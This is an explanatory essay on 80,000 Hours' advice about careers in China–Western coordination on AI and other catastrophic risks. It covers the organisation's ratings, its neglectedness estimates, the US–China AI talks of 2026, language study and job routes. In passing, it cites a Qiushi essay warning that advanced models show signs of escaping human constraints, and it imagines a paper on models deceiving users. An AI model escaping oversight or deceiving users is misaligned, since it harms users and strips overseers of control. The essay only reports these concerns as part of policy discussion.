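# 80,000 Hours on careers improving China–Western coordination on catastrophic risks

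## What 80,000 Hours has published on China careers

80,000 Hours, a non-profit careers service based in London, advises some of its readers to become experts on both China and a danger that could kill very large numbers of people, such as an engineered pandemic or an AI system that humans cannot control. It argues that nobody can manage these dangers well without China, and that very few people in the West understand both the country and the dangers. Following this advice usually means learning Chinese, spending a year or more in China, and then working in research, policy or an AI company.

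Benjamin Todd and William MacAskill founded the organisation in July 2011. They called it High Impact Careers for the first year or so, according to *80,000 Hours*, an encyclopedia entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's main discussion site. The present name refers to the length of a working life at forty hours a week, fifty weeks a year, for forty years. The organisation publishes articles and runs a podcast, a job board and free one-to-one advice calls. In its early years it strongly emphasised "earning to give", or taking a well-paid job to donate much of the salary. From about 2015 it moved towards jobs in research, advocacy and policy, and it published its China advice during that later period.

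80,000 Hours helped start effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to look for the most effective ways of doing good. It still counts itself part of the movement, but it ranks problems by its own best guesses rather than trying to average the members' views. On that basis, it gives top priority to existential risks, which could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects.

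There is a method behind the guesses. In 80,000 Hours' *How to choose which world problem to focus on*, the advice is to look for a problem that is big in scale, neglected and solvable. Scale covers how many people a problem affects, how severely and for how long. Neglectedness is how few people and resources the problem already has, which 80,000 Hours takes as a sign that one more person would matter more. Solvability is how much headway extra work would make. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* adds personal fit, or how well a given person would do the work, and expresses the other three as ratios to multiply together:

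good done per extra person = (good done ÷ share of problem solved) × (share of problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources) × (percentage increase in resources ÷ extra person)

The first ratio is scale, the second is solvability and the third is neglectedness. One newcomer enlarges a field of 50 people by 2 per cent, but a field of 5,000 by only 0.02 per cent. If the two problems are equal in scale and solvability, the newcomer does a hundred times as much good in the smaller field. Real comparisons are never this exact, because nobody can measure what share of, say, the mistrust between Washington and Beijing a year's work has removed. The case for China careers relies heavily on neglectedness, which one can at least try to count.

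80,000 Hours puts its China advice under careers. Its two main articles on China are "career reviews", which assess a line of work, rather than "problem profiles", which assess how pressing a problem is. The organisation names great power conflict, engineered pandemics and factory farming among its core problems, but does not list China itself as a problem. The two articles largely take the importance of the underlying problems as given and discuss whether knowing China is a good way to work on them.

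### Who counts as a China specialist

A global catastrophic risk is a danger that could severely harm people across the world, such as an engineered pandemic, nuclear war or uncontrolled AI. China–Western coordination means mutual understanding, contact and agreement between Chinese and Western governments, companies and researchers on a danger they share. It does not include recruiting Chinese people into effective altruism. 80,000 Hours' *Improving China-Western coordination on global catastrophic risks* (the coordination guide) argues against promoting effective altruism to a broad Chinese public and favours a small number of strong connections with experts there.

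80,000 Hours uses "China specialist" to mean someone who combines knowledge of China with knowledge of a pressing global problem. The coordination guide defines good knowledge as three or more years of studying the relevant topics or living in China. According to the guide, the specialist should also share effective altruism's outlook and be trusted by people in the movement, since part of the work is advising its organisations on China.

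Most China scholars fall outside this definition. A historian of the Tang dynasty or an economist who studies Chinese household saving may know the country far better than any graduate of a two-year language course, without needing to think about pandemics or AI. A diplomat who has spent a career on arms control with Beijing has both kinds of knowledge, but their job is to advance one government's interests. 80,000 Hours wants people who try to help everyone equally, and says this attitude is rare in foreign policy. This difference in aims is less clear in practice, because the guide also points readers towards government posts, where a specialist would have to serve a national interest at work whatever their private view.

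### The three articles

The site's first item on the subject was a June 2017 blog post about the Schwarzman Scholarship, a one-year master's programme at Tsinghua University in Beijing. The coordination guide, by Todd and Tse, followed on 28 February 2018 under the title *Improving Sino-Western coordination on global catastrophic risks and other key problems*. It added "China specialists" to the organisation's priority career paths. The old title described the contents better than the present one does, because the guide covers factory farming as well as AI, biological risk and nuclear security. 80,000 Hours considers factory farming a vast problem, but it is not a global catastrophic risk. When the guide was published, China had recently become the largest consumer of factory-farmed meat, and the guide lists more organisations to work for in animal welfare than in AI safety.

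The guide's last dated update was on 15 December 2023, the same day its audio version came out, Todd's *Improving China-Western coordination on global catastrophic risks* (2023). The recording credits only Todd, but 80,000 Hours elsewhere names both Todd and Brian Tse as authors. Todd, the organisation's co-founder, had studied Chinese in Beijing and Dalian. Tse later founded Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety and governance, and became its chief executive. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*, a podcast interview, he discusses China's rules on testing AI models before release and labelling their output, and where Chinese and American approaches overlap. He has followed the guide's advice more closely than anyone else connected with it, though a co-author's career is weak evidence that the path works for readers.

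80,000 Hours (2022) is a career review, published on 9 February 2022 with no named author, that narrowed the subject to AI and left out pandemics, nuclear weapons and farm animals. 80,000 Hours revised it in February 2026 and shortened its title from *China-related AI safety and governance paths* to *China-related AI safety and governance*. Its premise is that AI may be among the most important parts of the relationship between China and the United States, and that Britain and the European Union matter to the extent that their laboratories or regulations shape the technology. The review gives much more detail about jobs, including the names of Chinese companies, university laboratories and think tanks where a reader might work on safety. It is addressed to Chinese citizens as much as Westerners.

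The remaining article goes the other way and widens the map. Todd and Benjamin Hilton, then on the staff of 80,000 Hours, wrote the skill profile, 80,000 Hours' *Experience with an emerging power (especially China)*, which the site published in October 2023 and has updated since. It extends the argument to India, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Russia and Brazil, and then explains why China still comes first:

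- Russia has a weaker technology industry and a much smaller economy.
- India and Brazil seem less likely to lead in new technology, and India already has many English speakers who can bridge the gap.
- Saudi Arabia and the Emirates have the money and energy to matter in AI, but are nowhere near China, which builds its own frontier models.

This article describes a skill that a reader would combine with another, such as research or policy work. The older coordination guide now refers readers to it for most of the topics to learn and many of the first steps to take. 80,000 Hours is also more open here than in the other two about how little experience its advice is based on. It says it knows only a few people who have seriously tried to build this skill, so it is unsure what success looks like.

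### How strongly 80,000 Hours recommends the work

Each career review opens with a rating and a note on how much research it is based on. The coordination guide, based on a medium-depth investigation, is rated "Recommended", which means the path may be a well-suited reader's best way to have a social impact. The AI review, based on a shallow investigation, is rated "Sometimes recommended", which means the path will be the best option for some people if their personal fit is especially good. The skill profile has no rating.

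These labels deserve less weight than they first appear to. Both ratings depend on fit, so the difference between them is small. "Medium-depth" is also a generous description. The guide's list of career steps comes from several weeks of research by one expert 80,000 Hours commissioned, who also drew on his own studies and jobs in China. 80,000 Hours itself calls that work "very preliminary".

Taken at face value, the ratings put general China expertise above China-related work on AI. However, in June 2026, 80,000 Hours' *Top career paths* included China-related AI safety and governance but not the broader China path. It listed 24 lines of work, some still awaiting a full guide, with a separate entry for diplomacy. Six were marked "Key bottleneck", including grantmaking, pandemic prevention and American electoral politics, but China-related AI safety and governance was not.

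80,000 Hours has used this ordering for some time. In an undated social media thread, written after the AI review came out, it explained how it chose its top ten paths. It starts from the most pressing problems and asks what most holds back progress on them. It then looks for careers that would help and that at least 30 people could take up, and ranks these by impact, assuming a person would fit each equally well. In that round it added the AI path to the top ten and moved the broader "China specialists" path down to "sometimes recommended". Older archives of the site show the same order, with the AI path under "Top-recommended careers" and China–Western coordination listed in *All articles* under "Sometimes-recommended careers".

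The guide's label probably dates from before the reshuffle, but that would not explain the AI review's lower rating, which was still in place after the 2026 revision. The list is better evidence of what the organisation favours today, because its purpose is to compare career paths.

The preference for AI also fits a broader shift at 80,000 Hours. In *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), the organisation announced that it would put its proactive effort into helping people prepare for artificial general intelligence, a system that can do almost all intellectual tasks better than humans, while keeping its existing articles online. The coordination guide, which includes advice on pig welfare and disease surveillance, is still online.

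### The podcast interviews

The podcast is often the better source on what is happening in Chinese AI, as opposed to how to build a career around it. Both career reviews recommend episodes with Helen Toner, Jeffrey Ding, Sihao Huang and the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, whose episode is about what a "hyperspeed robot economy" might look like.

Helen Toner appeared on the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2019 and again in 2025. According to Clearer Thinking, another podcast, she had advised on AI policy at Open Philanthropy, a large grant-making foundation since renamed Coefficient Giving, and then lived in Beijing to study Chinese AI before joining the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. Her second interview, dated 5 November in CSET's *The Geopolitics of AGI* (2025), covered the Middle East as well as China. The host, Robert Wiblin, asked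 her why there seemed to be no direct diplomacy towards an agreement with China on advanced AI. Toner also said that American policy on selling AI chips to China, which CSET's analysis had helped to shape, had become muddled.

Jeffrey Ding, the guest in February 2020, writes ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing about AI into English. The 2023 version of the coordination guide used him as its example of someone on this path. In July 2024, Sihao Huang, then a technology and security policy fellow at the RAND Corporation, talked with 80,000 Hours about how advanced Chinese AI was and how the Chinese government regulated it.

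The podcast has returned to these questions several times in 2026. In March, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani argued that AI would probably not end nuclear deterrence. A conversation with Kokotajlo in late July was partly about how the United States and China could agree to slow AI development (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026). In the autumn, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (80,000 Hours, 2026) covered a series of lectures by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, and two interviews were directly relevant to a possible agreement with Beijing. Tom Milton, who runs a British hardware laboratory called Amodo Design, described tools that would let each country check how the other was using its AI chips. Julian Gewirtz, a historian who was senior director for China and Taiwan affairs at the National Security Council under President Biden, discussed which AI risks worry the Chinese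 leadership and what a realistic deal might contain.

The same batch of releases included a more adversarial video, in which podcast host Luisa Rodriguez reports that China's best models are only six months behind America's, largely because Chinese companies rent or smuggle American chips and copy American models. She argues that the US government already has the power to stop much of this, and that doing so could allow more time to test new models for safety.

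## Why more China expertise is said to be needed

The case for China careers runs across all three articles. Put together, it comes to five premises:

1. China matters a great deal to the largest risks, above all AI.
2. Safe AI benefits every country, so states that compete with one another will do too little to achieve it unless they coordinate.
3. Very few people work on that coordination.
4. Coordination is possible.
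5. One well-placed person can improve it.

The conclusion depends on all five claims, and the evidence for them is uneven. 80,000 Hours supports its claim about China's importance with many facts, and its claim about how few people work on coordination with a count of 60 staff.

### China's weight in the largest risks

In its coordination guide, 80,000 Hours expects China to play a central part in containing pandemics because it has nearly a fifth of the world's people. China also has nuclear weapons, and as North Korea's largest trading partner it can affect the chance of war on the Korean peninsula. 80,000 Hours ranks China third in AI, after the United States and Britain, and says Britain is a contender only because DeepMind, Google's AI company, has its headquarters in London.

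That ranking is out of date. Rodriguez's 2026 video put the best Chinese models about six months behind the best American ones, which leaves China a clear second. On chips, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that the most advanced Nvidia chip China could buy under licence was the second-tier H200. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he added that Chinese buyers had ordered few H200s while they tried to build their own chips, and that they were probably many years behind. Bessent has an interest in presenting American controls as effective. Still, China could be far behind in chips but close in models if its companies rely on American technology as heavily as Rodriguez argues.

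China is hard to leave out of any plan for AI because its companies are only six months behind American ones. If American companies agreed to hold back a dangerous type of model for a year, Chinese companies could build one about halfway through, and the rest of the pause would achieve little unless China had agreed to it too.

The best objection is that a country can be important without being the best place to work. If American companies reach each dangerous capability first, the people with the most influence over it are in San Francisco and Washington, and a reader with no ties to China may do more good there. The evidence for China's importance is also weaker for pandemics than for AI. China's large population may make natural outbreaks more likely to begin there, but the risk of an engineered one depends on laboratories and the few people able to misuse them.

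### Why competing states do too little

In the AI review, 80,000 Hours argues that reducing the danger from AI is a global public good, meaning that everyone benefits whether or not they contributed. A country that takes precautions bears all the drawbacks, such as slower AI progress at home, but gets only part of the benefit.

In an invented example of the problem, countries A and B each have a fifth of the world's people. A precaution costs the country that takes it 30 and is worth 100 to the world, so A and B each get 20 of that benefit.

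| | B takes the precaution | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| **A takes the precaution** | A gains 10, B gains 10 | A loses 10, B gains 20 |
| **A does not** | A gains 20, B loses 10 | neither gains |

A is better off by 10 if it refuses, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore refuse and get nothing, although an agreement would have given them 10 each and the rest of the world 120. A race makes this worse, because a country that slows down also loses ground to its rival. 80,000 Hours worries that companies and governments will cut corners on safety if they expect the winner to take most of the gains.

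The trap depends on how much each country thinks is at stake. If the precaution were worth 200 to the world, each country's own share would be 40, more than the cost, and both would take it without a treaty. A government that believed AI could kill its whole population would have a selfish reason to be careful. This is an objection to the premise as 80,000 Hours states it, but it also suggests that China specialists could achieve part of what an agreement would by persuading each side that the danger is real.

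80,000 Hours also says in its notes that coming first may be worth less than people assume, because a company that follows can learn from the leader's research. It adds that in industries such as pharmaceuticals, where being first is an advantage, regulation and legal liability help stop companies from neglecting safety. No regulator or court has comparable power over states, so this example is less reassuring about competition between them. Countries' successful cooperation to protect the ozone layer is a better precedent, though 80,000 Hours expects cooperation on AI to be harder because countries hope to gain so much from it.

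The review also uses power transition theory from international relations, which says that conflict becomes more likely when a challenger becomes roughly as powerful as the dominant state, especially if the challenger is unhappy with the existing order. 80,000 Hours acknowledges significant debate over whether the theory is robust and whether it applies to China and the United States this century. It concludes only that avoiding conflict may take great effort if the theory is robust and does apply.

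The argument does not need power transition theory. Any two countries would face the public-goods problem, even friendly ones, and the theory adds only a reason to expect that China and the United States will find it harder to solve. That also makes success less likely, so the theory does not clearly strengthen the case for the career.

Jeffrey Ding, who writes the ChinAI newsletter, doubts the comparison between AI competition and the Cold War arms race. In the interview *Jeff Ding on China, its AI dream* (Wiblin and Harris, 2020), he pointed out that each side could count missiles, whereas AI spreads through logistics, communications and the whole economy. He therefore expected less of an arms race. However, AI is also hard to limit by treaty because nobody can count it.

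### How few people work on it

In 2018, Todd and Tse guessed that within a few years the effective altruism movement would need at least 10 people with good knowledge of both China and a major risk. They suggested four people on AI, two on biological risks, two on foreign relations and one on another area, which adds up to nine. The guide's introduction gives a range of 10 to 20. To find these people, they wanted 30 or more to try the path seriously and a network of over 100 within two years.

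Those were targets for one movement, and the guide still carries them. The AI review instead estimates how many people work full-time on China–Western coordination on AI anywhere in the world:

fewer than 1,000 people in AI governance × less than 10 per cent of them on China = fewer than 100 people

The 10 per cent comes from a count in October 2021 at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research group, and the Partnership on AI, a non-profit. 80,000 Hours found that three of their 60 staff, including affiliates and research fellows, worked on China. That 5 per cent share would give 50 people. The 60 were not a random sample of the field, and even if they had been, three in 60 would be consistent with a true share of about 1 to 14 per cent, or 10 to 140 people. The review first gives 100 as an upper limit, then gives "around 100" as its estimate.

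These differences affect the value of the career because, by the neglectedness ratio, a newcomer counts for half as much in a field of 100 people as in a field of 50, and a tenth as much in a field of 500.

80,000 Hours kept the 2021 count of fifty when it revised the review in 2026, although the page has plenty of evidence of growth. It notes that more people have explored the area since 2018, and that the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and a Peking University group now publish safety research on frontier systems. It also lists eight Chinese think tanks and university departments that do AI-related work and have thousands of members between them. Most of those members presumably do not work on coordination with the West, but a sample of two Western organisations would miss all who do. The count is probably too low for 2026, but the page doesn't have enough information to tell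 by how much.

Deciding whom to count is harder. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that the two governments held their first AI dialogue in September 2026 under their trade consultations, an existing channel between economic officials. A survey of AI governance groups would not include these officials, and most of them would not meet 80,000 Hours' definition of a China specialist. If they can reach agreements anyway, the problem is less neglected than a count of specialists suggests.

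### Whether China and the United States can agree

80,000 Hours mostly cites official steps as evidence that China might cooperate. In 2023, China began requiring companies that offer generative AI to undergo security assessments and register their algorithms. In its AI governance framework 2.0, from 2025, China acknowledges that humans could lose control of AI and that AI could make chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons easier to misuse. Premier Li Qiang has proposed an international organisation to coordinate regulation. Leading Chinese institutions have set up the China AI Safety and Development Association, which 80,000 Hours dates to 2024, to bring together universities, companies and think tanks.

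In November 2026, an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, went further, warning that advanced models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. The party uses the journal to explain its thinking to its own members, so the essay is better evidence of that thinking than a speech to foreigners would be.

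None of this commits China to anything that would slow its own companies. Warnings are easy to issue, and a country that is behind has an obvious reason to favour limits on the leader. 80,000 Hours concludes only that the problem seems "somewhat tractable" compared with a world in which nobody in China was concerned, and that it remains highly uncertain how much anyone could increase coordination.

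Contact between the US and Chinese governments was a separate problem. Helen Toner said in her November 2025 interview that they were "barely talking at all". At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, they agreed to start a new round of talks on AI safety. Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former officials thought such talks would give Washington valuable insight into Beijing's advances and weaknesses.

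Talks sped up in September. On the 20th, Bessent proposed to Chinese officials in Manhattan that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents. The two sides kept chip export controls out of the discussion, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. Days later, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, both governments agreed to set up a channel for such incidents and to hold another dialogue in November. They could not agree on a name for the subject, so the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using President Trump's preferred term, and the Chinese announced an "AI Dialogue", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, found no major breakthroughs at the summit, though some experts valued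 the new working groups as a way to stop problems from escalating.

Two months later, on 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had yet said publicly who would staff the channel, which incidents they would report or what should happen after an alert. The article cited Christopher LaRoche's warning in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that, without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. Before the November talks, the Chinese commentator Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天) had also called for clearer rules in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, including a common definition of "major risk" and agreement on what to report, how quickly, and what to do about a side that failed to report.

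Bessent looked beyond alerts, saying in a speech on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also noted that Trump had said in September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved. The report by Xinhua, China's state news agency, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention a military agreement, but quotes Xi more generally on guarding against AI's safety risks and keeping AI under human control. In the same week, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's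 access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. As late as 24 November, Gilad Abiri's column for the Chinese business news outlet Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), described the promised dialogue as set for that month. It proposed that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

Toner's description no longer fits, because the two governments now talk about AI at the highest level, even while they tighten or resent export controls. Limited coordination is clearly possible, though they have not yet accepted any restriction on what either country's companies may build. The remaining work also looks suited to specialists, because it includes defining a "serious incident" in two languages so that engineers and officials on both sides understand the term the same way.

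### What one person can change

Useful work for specialists does not guarantee that any particular specialist will make a difference. 80,000 Hours gives four conditions for a very large impact:

- The person is in a position to influence a key decision at the time when somebody has to make it.
- They have the judgement and expertise to influence it for the better.
- AI turns out to have major dangers or benefits.
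- The coordination problem is solvable, but would not have solved itself.

80,000 Hours thinks it somewhat unlikely that all four will hold, so the median outcome is little impact. It still recommends the work because the expected impact, the average across all possible outcomes, is large, and because the work has backup options.

In an invented example, the four conditions have chances of 10, 40, 70 and 30 per cent, each assuming the earlier ones hold. The chance that all four hold is then 0.84 per cent, or about one in 120. If success is worth 1,000 units of good and an ordinary career in China policy is worth 1, the average is about 9.4 units, although more than 99 people in 100 would achieve only 1. That average is higher than the 5 units a safe job would always produce. But if the chance of being in the right position were 2 per cent instead of 10, the average would fall to about 2.7,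 and the safe job would be better on average.

The recommendation depends on which figure is closer to the truth, and nobody knows. 80,000 Hours itself suggests in a note that a smart, motivated person would plausibly have struggled to make the Industrial Revolution go better or worse. The calculation also leaves out the harm a specialist could do, and including it would lower the average.

The 2026 talks affect the last condition by making it more plausible both that the problem has a solution and that governments will find it without the reader's help.

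### From knowing China to cooperating with it

The five premises omit the assumption that people who understand China will use that understanding to improve coordination. They can also use it to compete. CSET, which the AI review recommends as a place to work, has researched export controls on the equipment used to make advanced chips. These controls are meant to hold China back. To design them well, an analyst has to find out which machines Chinese factories cannot yet make for themselves, which takes the same language skills and technical knowledge as preparing for a dialogue.

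80,000 Hours partly recognises this. It warns that national security think tanks may face pressure to serve policymakers' wish for strategic advantage, and it expects research groups with a longer-term focus to have more freedom. Work on export controls can also be motivated by safety. Rodriguez argued for controls on the grounds that a larger American lead would leave more time for testing. Someone who accepts that argument could reasonably believe that working on controls reduces the risk, but they would not be improving coordination, which the case for these careers rests on.

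A better defence is that accurate knowledge can reduce dangerous mistakes whoever pays for it. Ding's 2018 report, *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, set out to correct four myths that he thought were common in the West:

- **China's AI strategy began with the central government's plan of July 2017.** Chinese companies and local governments were already at work, and the centre was partly following them.
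- **The state directs Chinese AI from the top down.** Ministries, companies, laboratories and local governments pursued their own plans, which sometimes conflicted.
- **China had overtaken the United States.** Ding's index of data, hardware, research and commercial activity put China's capabilities at about half of America's.
- **Nobody in China discussed AI safety or ethics.** Ding found substantive discussion, including a book from the research institute of the technology company Tencent.

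Ding told Wiblin and Harris that many Western observers read the 2017 plan as proof that their own countries had to catch up. Chinese strategists believed they were behind, because the Obama administration had issued three papers on AI in 2016. Each side was using the other's plans as a reason to hurry, and government agencies had an incentive to encourage this because warning of a lost lead helped them ask for money. An analyst who could read both sets of documents might have weakened the case for rushing on either side, even while working for one of the governments.

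Schneider and Prasad have criticised English-language analysis of China as weak, which further suggests that analysts with China expertise are in short supply.

However, Ding later called his index a very rough first attempt; it used the number of mobile phone users as a proxy for a country's advantage in data. Its main finding is also out of date. An honest analyst in 2018 could tell Washington that China was far behind, but one who accepts Rodriguez's estimate would now have to give the less reassuring report that it is close behind. That could persuade officials to negotiate or to tighten the controls again.

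## The recommended routes: language, research and unofficial dialogue

In its skill profile, 80,000 Hours tells a beginner to combine three things as quickly as possible:

- knowledge of how one country affects one global problem, such as what Chinese officials think about AI safety
- contacts among the people already working on that problem
- a general grasp of the language and culture, which probably takes at least a year of living in the country

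Gaining all of these at once is hard because the contacts are mostly in a few places, such as the San Francisco Bay Area, London, Oxford and Boston, while the best place to learn Chinese is China. 80,000 Hours also thinks that, before focusing on China, many beginners should build a skill such as research or policy work, which they could still use if they lost interest in the country.

80,000 Hours hopes that after one or two years the reader will have a growing network in the country, near-fluency or something equally impressive, a fairly stable job related to the country and some knowledge of a global problem. This schedule is tight, because 80,000 Hours estimates in the same article that learning Chinese alone takes about 18 months of full-time study.

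### Learning Chinese

In its coordination guide, 80,000 Hours estimates that conversational fluency in Chinese takes 6–18 months of full-time study. The US Foreign Service Institute, which trains American diplomats, estimates that a native English speaker needs about 2,200 class hours to speak and read Mandarin at a general professional level, compared with 575–600 for Spanish or French. Completing 2,200 hours in 18 months would take about 28 hours of class a week. Completing them in six months would take about 85, so the six-month figure must refer to a much lower standard than the institute's.

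The guide recommends living in China, trying to speak only Chinese, and spending as much time as possible in one-to-one conversation. For vocabulary, it suggests an app that repeats each word at increasing intervals, loaded with common words and the ones the learner needs. It suggests starting with a university course, usually three hours every morning, and later switching entirely to private lessons. Todd says he learned two to three times faster than normal this way and has seen others do the same, but he does not say how he measured this, so the figure is not a reliable basis for planning.

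At 15 hours a week, a university course would provide 1,170 hours over 78 weeks. A student who wanted to reach 2,200 would need another 1,030 hours with a tutor, or about 13 a week. At the guide's prices, the whole plan would cost:

| | Beijing or Shanghai | A cheaper city, such as Wuhan |
|---|---|---|
| Tuition, $300–500 a month | $5,400–9,000 | $5,400–9,000 |
| Living costs, $1,200 or $600 a month | $21,600 | $10,800 |
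| Tutor, $10 an hour | $10,300 | $10,300 |
| **Total** | **$37,300–40,900** | **$26,500–30,100** |

These are 2018 prices, and they leave out flights, holidays and the salary the student gives up. Teaching English could pay for much of the cost. The skill profile quotes pay of $15,000–30,000 a year plus accommodation, sometimes for four hours' work a day, but a teacher spends those hours speaking English instead of Chinese.

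80,000 Hours is much less sure about formal written Chinese, which differs so much from conversation that it seems to take at least several years of hard study. The skill profile says that learning to write Chinese "isn't clearly worth it". But it also says the best jobs probably require fluency, and gives the example of being able to write a newspaper article about biotechnology in Chinese. These two pieces of advice conflict. The higher standard makes sense for someone who will negotiate or publish in Chinese, but an analyst in London mostly needs to read it.

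Translation software helps most with reading. In 2020, Ding told Wiblin and Harris that people should put as much effort as they could into Mandarin if they already knew some or enjoyed languages. About 60 per cent of his reading on Chinese AI was in Mandarin. But he thought someone with no Chinese could start by reading the best English analysis and choosing documents to machine-translate. He began every translation for his newsletter with Google Translate, then corrected it line by line.

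In 2024, Ding published a Chinese translator's essay in ChinAI's *Is translation already dead in the AI era?* She had tested Google Translate and ChatGPT on an English sentence about whether bilingual children are slower to learn to speak, which began "There was limited evidence to suggest". Both translations meant that there was some evidence for this, when the English meant that there was too little to support the claim. The same mistake in a paper on whether a model deceives its users could needlessly alarm a Chinese official. Models have improved a great deal since then, so this test is weak evidence about translation in 2026.

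By April 2025, Ding was discussing automated translation as a way to close gaps in knowledge, in Future of Life Institute's *Inside China's AI Strategy* (2025). A year later, Ding's *ChinAI Newsletter* was still running, in its eighth year. Ren Wen, a dean of translation at Beijing Foreign Studies University, told Our Today that AI could replace some low- and mid-level work but was unlikely to displace the best interpreters soon. She trains interpreters, so she has a stake in the answer. According to the same article, fear of leaks keeps AI out of sensitive political translation, regardless of its quality.

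Machine translation has therefore weakened the case for learning to read Chinese more than the case for learning to speak it. The guide's main reasons for learning Chinese were social. Many people in China speak no English, and learning the language makes it easier to form friendships and shows that a foreigner is serious.

Fluency also does not guarantee good judgement. According to The Loop's *Lost in translation*, Britain's Foreign Office has more diplomats with Mandarin certificates than it had French speakers a generation ago, yet Western governments still misread China.

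### Scholarships and degrees

The Schwarzman Scholarship covers all the costs of a year at Tsinghua. The Yenching Scholarship, at Peking University, also lasts a year and offers more courses in the humanities. Both are extremely competitive, and applicants need a strong degree and an impressive achievement outside their studies. Part of the benefit is meeting the other students. Huang was a Schwarzman Scholar in Beijing in 2022–23, so he was there when ChatGPT came out and Chinese officials rushed to write rules for it.

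The guide says that both scholarships accept Chinese citizens and foreigners. 80,000 Hours was still telling readers to apply when it revised the AI review in February 2026, which is some evidence that both remain open to Americans and Chinese, but applicants should check the current rules. According to the skill profile, about a fifth of all American students in China are Schwarzman Scholars. A single selective programme could make up that large a share only if very few Americans were studying there.

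For longer degrees, 80,000 Hours recommends attending the highest-ranked university that will admit the reader, even outside China, because there are other ways to spend time in the country. It suggests studying economics, international relations or security studies, or a technical subject such as machine learning for those who want to work on future technology. The School of Advanced International Studies at Johns Hopkins University offers a dual degree with Tsinghua. Ding also recommended the school, where students could spend an optional year in Nanjing.

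Chinese students who want to study in the West can apply for the Rhodes Scholarship at Oxford, which takes about four people a year from mainland China and one from Hong Kong. The China Oxford Scholarship has up to 20 places. Britain vets Chinese applicants for postgraduate study in AI, so winning a scholarship may not be enough to study AI there.

Americans may also have fewer options for studying China at home. In 2026, the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill closed all six of its area-studies centres, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The False Hope of AI for Warzone Language Needs* (2026).

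### Research, policy and translation jobs

Wiblin admitted in the 2020 interview that 80,000 Hours had persuaded people to become China specialists without giving them enough concrete suggestions. The AI review has since filled much of that gap. 80,000 Hours describes these entry conditions:

| Work | Who is likely to get in | When citizenship matters |
|---|---|---|
| Think tanks in the US and Britain | People with Mandarin and a background in international relations, China or security studies | For the few American posts that need a security clearance, which only US citizens can get |
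| Research groups with a long-term focus | People who can propose and run their own projects | Not usually |
| Chinese think tanks and university policy departments | Graduates of top Chinese universities, ideally with a technical first degree and a master's in public policy | Nearly always, because foreigners find these jobs hard to get |
| Safety research in Chinese companies and university laboratories | Researchers with a degree from a top graduate school and papers in leading AI journals | Less than in policy work, though living in China without good Chinese is hard |
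| Translation | People with experience of technical translation, often as freelancers | Not usually |

An analyst at a **Western think tank** studies Chinese AI, writes recommendations and briefs officials. These analysts can also influence public debate, because reporters often quote them. Staff from CSET, GovAI and the Center for a New American Security have testified before the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. Testimony is good evidence of access, but it does not show that anyone followed the advice. The choice of employer matters because Chinese counterparts may not want to work with someone from a think tank they regard as hostile.

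Researchers at **long-term research groups**, such as GovAI and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, have more freedom to examine how Chinese politics would affect the use of advanced AI, or how Chinese and foreign companies could avoid racing each other. 80,000 Hours does not know how many full-time China specialists these groups can employ, and suggests offering to volunteer or work on contract, which most readers would do as a side project until a job opens.

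Researchers at **Chinese think tanks** may have the most direct route to government, because nearly all of these institutions have ties to the state. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, heads the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua, and most of its members are retired officials. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, which belongs to the industry ministry, gives advice and runs safety tests. Ding's newsletter reported in March 2026 that the academy had launched that year's round of tests.

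Someone with a short chain of contacts to one ministry may still not reach the person who decides. Huang said in 2024 that the internet regulator, the science ministry and the industry ministry all had a claim to regulate AI, and that officials from several bodies told visitors they were in charge.

**Safety researchers in Chinese companies** can make widely used models safer and, if they become senior, help write industry standards. 80,000 Hours names DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen team and Moonshot AI among possible employers. It recommends this route only under managers who already care about the risks, since a newcomer will struggle to persuade those who don't and may simply speed up AI development. University laboratories offer similar work and the chance to teach. Researchers at Peking University have worked with Alibaba on alignment, the task of getting AI systems to do what people intend.

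Foreigners now have a somewhat better chance of getting these technical jobs. In October 2025, China launched the K visa, which lets foreign scientists and engineers stay longer and work more flexibly.

People without a technical background can look for policy jobs in the same companies. Tencent and Alibaba have research institutes that deal with policy, and DeepSeek has advertised for an "AGI Legal Counsel". American and British AI companies rarely advertise policy jobs focused on China, but an employee who knows the country could start a research exchange with a Chinese laboratory or warn colleagues how an announcement will sound in Beijing.

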